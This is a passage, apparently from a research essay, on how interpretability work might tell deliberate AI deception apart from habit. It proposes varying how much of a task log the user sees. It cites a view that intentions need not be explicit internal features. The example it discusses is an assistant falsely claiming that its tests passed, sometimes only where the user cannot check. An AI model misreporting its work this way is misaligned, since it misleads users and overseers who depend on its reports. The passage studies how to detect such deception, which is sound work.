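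A log can't rule out habit, however, because an assistant might write "they all passed" at the end of every task. Smith and colleagues consider a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play outside, and suggest checking what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers could similarly vary what the user knows by letting the user see all of the log, half of it or none. If the assistant makes the same false claim every time, habit is the better explanation. If it lies only about the part that the user can't see, its choice of lie depends on the user's beliefs, and the case for a plan is much stronger. Researchers could then check whether the candidate feature's activity before each report changes with what the user can see.

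Even this would not settle whether an intention has to be a feature. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behaviour. On their view, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although the program may have no representation of them and may find each one afresh by searching through possible moves. If a language model deceived people in a comparable way, we could rightly say that it intended to deceive them, even though a search for a deception feature would find nothing.
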